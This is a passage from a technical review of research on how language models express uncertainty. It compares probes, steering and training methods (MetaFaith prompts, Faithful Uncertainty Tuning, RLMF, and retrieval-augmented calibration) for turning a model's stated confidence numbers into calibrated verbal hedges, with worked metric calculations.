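Kumaran and colleagues used ten labels, such as "Almost certain", in their main experiments and got similar results with numbers. So labels and numbers probably draw on the same stored evaluation. It is unknown whether hedges do too, because the answers in the dataset contained none. The researchers checked for hedges to make sure they were not simply detecting hedging language.

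A successful linear probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Kumaran and colleagues could predict both correctness and stated confidence from activations at positions where steering had no effect on the model's ratings. The same caution applies to the probe that Lin and colleagues used on GPT-3.

### Numbers may also be separate from accuracy

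A model's stated confidence, like its hedges, may leave out internal information about whether its answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the model's stated confidence separated them at a near-chance level.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B answered a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it stated. They compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, from which they conclude that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately.

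That conclusion is stronger than the cosine can support. A linear probe's prediction is a weighted sum of activations. If two probes have weights **w**₁ and **w**₂, and the activations have covariance matrix Σ, the covariance between the probes' predictions is

$$\mathbf{w}_1^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_2.$$

The two probes' predictions can be strongly correlated even when their weights are perpendicular. Suppose two activations have a correlation of 0.8, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second. The cosine between the probes is 0, but their predictions have a correlation of 0.8. Miao and Ungar also used different prompts, measuring accuracy while the model answered questions and confidence while it rated its chances of being correct without answering.

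Models' behavior also suggests that stated confidence measures something besides accuracy. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for labels and 0.20 for numbers, but only 0.02 for token probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction derived from its stated confidence also changed how often it said "I don't know".

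Numbers and hedges could therefore share an internal signal that reflects how readily the model commits to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. This would fit the many refusals that Ji and colleagues produced by steering, but nobody has shown that the directions behind numbers and hedges are related. If they are, training that ties the signal more closely to accuracy could improve both, but training that changes only how the model converts the signal into a number would leave hedges unchanged.

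### From numbers to wording

None of these studies compares the internal features behind stated numbers with those behind hedges in prose on the same questions. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) come closest in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They studied three reasoning models, which often propose an answer several times before settling on it. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then derived a confidence direction from the difference between high and low ratings.

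In Olmo 3 32B, steering along this direction toward low confidence lowered the average rating by 3.5 points and made a next word such as "Wait" or "But" 36 percentage points more likely. So a direction found from numbers can also affect words that signal doubt.

Cheng and colleagues derived another direction from the difference between proposals that the model settled on and those it went on to question. This direction controlled words such as "Wait" about as well as the confidence direction did but hardly changed the ratings, so steering can change how hesitant a model sounds with little effect on the number it states. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.03, even though both affected the same behavior. This is another reason not to treat a low cosine as proof of separate processes.

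The evidence on hedges themselves is more limited. Cheng and colleagues had the models rewrite their proposals while steering them, and report that the wording became either more or less confident, but they give only examples, with no counts or scores. In one, Olmo 3 first wrote "I think the answer is 107" and then questioned it. When steered toward high confidence, it wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107 and settled on that answer, but it still used "I think".

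In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) started with words that express doubt or certainty and calculated which directions of change in a model's activations would make those words more likely. These directions helped predict errors when combined with the entropy of the model's token probabilities, and steering along them could make a model hesitate even on simple questions. Researchers could use them to test whether steering a model toward words of doubt also lowers the probabilities it states, and whether both effects are larger for answers that are likely to be wrong.

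## Can calibrated numbers be turned into calibrated hedges?

A developer can convert a model's stated confidence into a hedge without relying on the model to write the hedge itself. If the model states that it is 60% confident in a sentence, a program can look up phrases that people read as about 60%, and a second model can work one of them into the sentence. This conversion keeps most of the information in the number. But it works even if the first model never hedges, so it doesn't show whether training a model on numbers also improves the hedges it writes unaided.

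### Prompting for better hedges

The easiest alternative is a better prompt. In the MetaFaith study, Liu and colleagues tested how much prompts can improve faithful calibration, measured with cMFG, on 16 models and ten datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often sounded certain even when their sampled answers disagreed. A model that never hedges is expected to score 0.5. Scores far below that are hard to interpret, because cMFG averages over ten bands of intrinsic confidence, and some bands may contain few answers or none.

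Short instructions to express uncertainty helped a little, and their wording hardly mattered. Even with the best-scoring prompt for each model and dataset, the averages were only 0.50 to 0.62. Twelve strategies that were more elaborate, such as worked examples, step-by-step instructions and promised rewards, added at most 0.08 to any model's average on three sets of factual questions.

Techniques for factual calibration were no more dependable. Liu and colleagues combined three of them with an instruction to hedge, on four models and four datasets. Temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities by a single factor, raised cMFG in eight of the 16 model-dataset pairs and lowered it in five. Fact-and-Reflection, which has the model recall facts and reflect on them before its confidence is extracted, lowered cMFG to between 0.17 and 0.29. Shifting Attention to Relevance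 (SAR), which estimates uncertainty mainly from the tokens that matter most to the meaning, gave a cMFG between 0.10 and 0.17.

Liu and colleagues conclude that factual calibration methods harm faithful calibration, but the SAR scores are too low to take at face value. SAR estimates uncertainty and doesn't rewrite the answer, so it is unlikely to have made the wording so much worse. The scores may have fallen because SAR changed the estimate of intrinsic confidence. The temperature scaling results are easier to interpret and suggest that a method designed for numbers may or may not help with hedges.

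MetaFaith is a procedure for writing prompts. It uses a master prompt to have a strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write instructions that draw on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The most effective instructions described the model receiving them as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. The table shows cMFG on PopQA, as a range where prompts from GPT-4o and Claude gave different averages.

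| Model | Plain instruction to hedge | Examples of hedges only | Examples and metacognitive description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Just showing the models the examples of hedges produced between half and three-quarters of the improvement.

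#### What a constant hedge would score

Some of the improvement could also come from hedging everything. Suppose a model's wording always conveys the same probability *d*, whatever its intrinsic confidence. Because cMFG gives every level of intrinsic confidence equal weight, the model's score is

$$\text{cMFG} = 1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = \tfrac{1}{2} + d(1-d).$$

A model that never hedges has *d* = 1 and scores 0.5. A model that writes "possibly" in every answer, with *d* = 0.5, scores 0.75. That equals the best result in the table, even though readers can't use its hedges to judge which answers to doubt. Wording unrelated to confidence scores 0.5 only if it is always at one end of the scale, although Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score for any such wording.

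A score below 0.75 therefore doesn't show that a model hedges the right answers, although it may. Liu and Cohan's results give some reason to doubt it, since a similar prompt moved the values of each model's hedges closer together. Still, people preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the plain instruction 83% of the time.

### Fine-tuning on converted confidence

Fine-tuning can teach a model to hedge by training it on answers whose hedges are derived from numerical probabilities. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024), Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur converted a model's estimated probability of being correct into a phrase, worked the phrase into the answer, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They aimed for factual calibration.

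Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the fine-tuning method that Eikema and colleagues tested on PopQA, works similarly but takes its numbers from how consistent the model's sampled answers are, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Tao and colleagues also used disagreement among samples when they trained Qwen3-8B to hedge.

For each sampled answer, a program takes the share of the other samples that agree with it and looks up the matching hedge in a dictionary based on how people read probability words. "Possible" covers shares above 0.40 and up to 0.55, "likely" covers those above 0.55 and up to 0.70, and "certain" covers those above 0.90. The model then trains on its own answers with the hedges added.

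The training data includes rare answers, so it may pair one name with "very likely" and another with "almost impossible" for the same question. The aim is to train the model to add a hedge that matches each name's probability without changing that probability. After training, the distribution of OLMo2 13B's answers to PopQA questions stayed close to the original.

OLMo2 13B was trained only on PopQA, but it also improved on other questions. Its cMFG was 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.60 and 0.59 for the original model when asked to express uncertainty. The trained model's scores are barely above what a model could get by always saying "possibly", but it varied its hedges. On PopQA, it used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its answers and "very likely" or "certain" in 9%.

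The 54% is evidence of a weakness in the method. Someone who has only a wild guess about who directed a film would normally say "I don't know", not "It is impossible that Smith directed it". "Impossible" is also too strong for an answer with a 5% chance of being right. Such sentences score well on the metric because their stated confidence is close to the model's consistency, but few people would find them helpful.

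#### Numbers learned separately

Eikema and colleagues also trained a numerical version, with an added component that predicts confidence from OLMo2 13B's internal representations. It scored 0.81 on PopQA and 0.78 on each of the other two datasets, compared with 0.78, 0.76 and 0.77 for the hedges. The numbers' small lead may come from the scoring, because a judge has to interpret hedges but not numbers. So hedges were about as easy to learn as numbers when both had suitable training targets.

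Transfer would mean that a model trained on one form improves at the other without being trained on it. The researchers trained the two versions separately, so their result isn't evidence of transfer.

### Training numbers and rewriting the answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026) uses two models. Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF) trains the first to put a faithful confidence number after each sentence, and the second replaces those numbers with hedges.

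#### The reward

Before reinforcement learning, a round of fine-tuning teaches the model to write a confidence between 0.00 and 1.00 after each sentence. During reinforcement learning, the model writes 32 answers to each question. A judge model checks each sentence against other sampled answers to estimate the model's intrinsic confidence, *gᵢ*. If the model states confidence *cᵢ* for sentence *i* of an answer with *N* sentences, the faithfulness reward is

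$$r_{\text{faith}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - g_i)^2.$$

The squared penalty resembles the one in RLCR, but its target is the model's consistency instead of whether the answer is right. The full reward also includes correctness. With *a* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c̄* for the average stated confidence, it is

$$R = 12\,r_{\text{faith}} + \bigl[1 - (\bar c - a)^2\bigr] + a + \text{format score}.$$

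The weight of 12 largely settles any conflict between faithful and factual calibration. For an answer of one sentence with intrinsic confidence *g* and a true chance *q* of being right, the best number to state under this reward is

$$c = \frac{12g + q}{13}.$$

If the model gives the same false answer every time, *g* is 1 and *q* is 0, so the best number is 92%.

#### Scaling by self-judgment

Reinforcement learning of this kind compares each answer's reward with the group average. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer. RLMF adjusts the advantage according to how well the model judges its own performance.

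After each answer, a separate prompt asks the model how likely its stated confidence is to match its true confidence. Let *P* be its reply, from 0 to 1, and let *F* be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.10 of the estimated intrinsic confidence. The quality of the self-judgment is

$$Z = 1 - (P - F)^2.$$

Let *f* be the weighted faithfulness reward and *o* the sum of the other rewards, with a bar for the group average. The advantage is

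$$A = (o - \bar o) + \begin{cases}(f-\bar f)(1+Z) & \text{if } f > \bar f,\\ f-\bar f & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model states 0.62 for a one-sentence answer when its intrinsic confidence is 0.60, so *F* is 1. Suppose also that the answer is more faithful than average. If the model gives itself a 0.9 chance of having matched, *Z* is 0.99 and the faithfulness part of the advantage is multiplied by 1.99. If it gives itself a 0.3 chance, the multiplier is 1.51. Training encourages the answer in both cases, but more strongly when the self-judgment is accurate.

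The scaling also increases the weight on every answer with above-average faithfulness, even when the self-judgment is poor but not completely wrong. Some of its benefit could come from that extra weight. The paper tests several variations but not a constant multiplier, which would separate the effect of the extra weight from that of the self-judgment.

Self-judgment also helps choose the training questions. The model answers PopQA questions with hedges and rates how well its wording matches its confidence. Training uses the 1,000 highest-rated and the 1,000 lowest-rated questions. For Llama3.1-8B, this raised the final score to 0.84, from 0.80 with randomly chosen questions.

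#### Results before and after rewriting

The paper uses a revised metric called cMFG\*. It sorts answers by intrinsic confidence, divides them into equal-sized groups, and weights each group by the width of the confidence range it covers, so a model isn't penalized for confidence levels it never reaches. The table gives averages over ten datasets.

| Method | Form scored | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
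|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Hedges | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | Hedges | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Hedges | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-judgment scaling | Numbers | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF | Numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF with rewriting | Hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Rewriting lowered Llama3.1-8B's score by 0.02 and left Qwen3-8B's unchanged. On some datasets the score rose, for example from 0.81 to 0.86 for Llama3.1-8B on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. The rewriter had no new information about that model's confidence, so a rise of this size probably reflects how the judge scores the wording.

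A constant hedge can score more than 0.75 on the revised metric if the model's intrinsic confidence covers only part of the scale. But the RLMF results also hold on the original cMFG, with scores that a constant hedge couldn't explain. Llama3.1-8B scored 0.82 with numbers and 0.84 after rewriting, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81 and 0.83.

The original Llama3.1-8B's scores on all ten datasets are identical to those MetaFaith reported for its best ordinary prompts on the older metric, so the baseline may come from that study. If so, the fair comparison on the older metric is 0.60 against 0.82 or 0.84, still a large improvement.

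The researchers also tested three commercial models with a metacognitive prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. Newer models have since overtaken all three, and the researchers turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. The comparison still shows that a small model with suitable training can express its own consistency better than a much more capable model with only a prompt.

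#### How far the results generalize

RLMF's reinforcement learning used one dataset, but the earlier fine-tuning used examples from all ten datasets in the paper's generalization claim, each labeled with the model's intrinsic confidence. The claim that RLMF generalizes to ten datasets after training on one is therefore true only of the reinforcement learning. Without the fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's average was 0.69 instead of 0.83, while Llama3.1-8B's dropped much less.

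Qwen3-8B scored 0.51 without self-judgment scaling, but the researchers report that ordinary reinforcement learning often led to malformed text. Some of the difference between 0.51 and 0.83 may therefore come from unusable output rather than poor judgment of confidence.

Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama3.1-8B and from 55% to 57% for Qwen3-8B. The Brier scores also improved, but they compare correctness with the models' intrinsic confidence, not with the numbers or hedges the models expressed. The results therefore don't show whether answers marked "80%", or answers with the hedge that replaces that number, are right about 80% of the time.

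### From 60% to a hedge

Suppose someone asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and a model answers 1932 in 12 of 20 samples. Its intrinsic confidence in that answer is about 0.6.

The dictionary used by Eikema and colleagues maps 0.6 to "likely". Their training data would contain "It is likely that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", and after training the model would write such sentences itself.

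A model trained with RLMF would instead write "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" and add a confidence of 0.60. A program then picks 20 hedges at random from the matching band of a dictionary, which groups phrases by their average human rating into bands 0.05 wide. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives the sentence, the phrases and a description of the desired style. It removes any existing hedge and might write "I think the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932".

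Choosing from many phrases makes the text less repetitive. Three graduate students compared RLMF answers with answers from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in 120 cases. They judged the RLMF answers more natural 98% of the time and more helpful 95% of the time, counting ties as half. The Faithful Uncertainty Tuning answers sometimes hedged a refusal, as in "It is very likely that I do not have enough information".

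#### Distributions instead of single values

A dictionary with one value per phrase doesn't capture disagreement among readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh et al., May 2026) represents both the model's confidence and the meaning of each phrase as a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it becomes narrower as the concentration, α + β, increases.

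In the bridge example, the 12 answers that agree and the eight that don't give α = 12 and β = 8. The mean, μ, is 0.6 and the concentration is 20. The next step adjusts the mean with Platt scaling, a correction learned from answers already marked right or wrong:

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w\,\text{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(\mu) = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

The function σ turns the result back into a probability. Suppose the model is usually overconfident, with *w* = 1 and *b* = −0.4. The logit of 0.6 is about 0.4, so the correction lowers the logit to about zero and the mean to 0.50. The method keeps the concentration at 20, which gives α = β = 10.

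A program then searches for phrases whose distributions resemble this one. For example, "possibly" and "there's an even chance" might both have a mean of 0.5 but concentrations of 5 and 20, because readers disagree more about "possibly". A dictionary of single values would treat the two phrases as equivalent, but the program would choose the second. A rewriting model might then produce "There's an even chance that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932".

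The same agreement among samples has now led to "likely", "I think" and "there's an even chance". The last hedge is weaker because the corrected number measures the model's chance of being right, not its consistency. A developer therefore has to decide what a number should measure before choosing words for it.

Matching the spread makes less sense when the confidence comes from sampled answers, because the concentration then equals the number of samples, whatever the answers are. Doubling the samples to forty, with the same level of agreement, would double the concentration, and the program would look for phrases that readers agree on more closely. But a phrase's spread measures disagreement among readers, which doesn't depend on the number of samples. Matching is easier to justify when the original distribution also comes from readers' ratings of the model's wording, another option that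 Yeh and colleagues tested.

#### How well the hedges matched

Yeh and colleagues tested five open-weight models on exam questions, reading comprehension and questions that invite common misconceptions. They learned the correction from 30% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. Using agreement among samples, they reduced the ECE of the wording by 45% to 59% on average, depending on the dataset. When the correction came from a different dataset, the reduction was 30% to 62%.

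These results are more stable across datasets than those from marker dictionaries learned from a model's own hedges. One likely reason is that the method replaces the model's wording with phrases whose values are fixed in advance, and uses Platt scaling to correct for overconfidence separately.

When Yeh and colleagues gave the rewriter the calibrated distribution without suggested phrases from the dictionary, it preserved the content of the answers just as well. But its wording matched the intended confidence less closely, and calibration was worse.

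The method can separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as the confidence signal it starts with, because Platt scaling with a positive *w* keeps the answers in the same order. The best version also takes a lot of compute to run, because it samples 20 answers to each question. RLMF moves that compute to training, but it still needs a second model to rewrite each answer.

Both evaluations rely on language models to judge the wording. Yeh and colleagues used the same three models to assign values to the phrases and to score the final answers, which could make the match look better than it would to human readers, although they checked the three models against human ratings. In the RLMF experiments, the phrases had human ratings, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both rewrote the answers and scored them. Replacing the rewriter with GPT-5-mini gave scores of 0.79 and 0.84 for the two trained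 models, so Gemini's rating of its own writing doesn't explain the result.

Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" in a different sense from the other papers. Their measure is how much a reader would have to change their mind on learning whether the answer was right:

$$\text{FD} = (\alpha + \beta)\,\text{KL}(S^{*}\,\|\,S),$$

where *S* is the distribution of confidence, *S*\* is the same distribution updated with the outcome, and KL measures the difference between them. A confidently worded wrong answer scores badly even if the model repeats it every time. An improvement on this measure is therefore closer to factual calibration than to faithful calibration.

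### Has the model learned to hedge?

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning teaches a model to hedge on its own. The dictionary and the rewriting model create its training examples, but the trained model can work without them. In RLMF and Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration, a program selects the phrases and a rewriter inserts them into each answer. Without the rewriter, an RLMF model produces plain sentences followed by numbers.

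One way to test whether RLMF's numerical training also improved hedging would be to ask the trained model to answer in ordinary prose, without numbers or suggested phrases, and compare its hedges with the original model's. The appendices to *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* report tests of the rewards, training questions, rewriting models and number of suggested hedges, but no test of this kind.

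The closest experiment used Qwen3-8B as the rewriter. The hedged answers scored 0.82 for the trained Llama3.1-8B and 0.83 for the trained Qwen3-8B, about the same as with Gemini. A small model can therefore insert a hedge of the right strength when given a list of suitable phrases, which is easier than deciding how much doubt to express and finding the words for it.

The experiments in MetaFaith, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and RLMF also don't test the reverse direction, in which a model trained only on hedges then has to state numbers. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning has a numerical version, but it was trained on numerical targets.

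For many products, converting numbers into hedges may be enough. Readers see only the final sentence, and a well-placed "probably" is useful whichever model wrote it. But a faithful rewriter also preserves mistakes in the number. In one example from the RLMF paper, an untrained Llama3.1-8B stated 98% confidence that the designer Joseph Urban was born in Zara. A faithful rewriter would have written that Urban was almost certainly born there, even though the model's intrinsic confidence was only 0.15 and Urban was born in Vienna.
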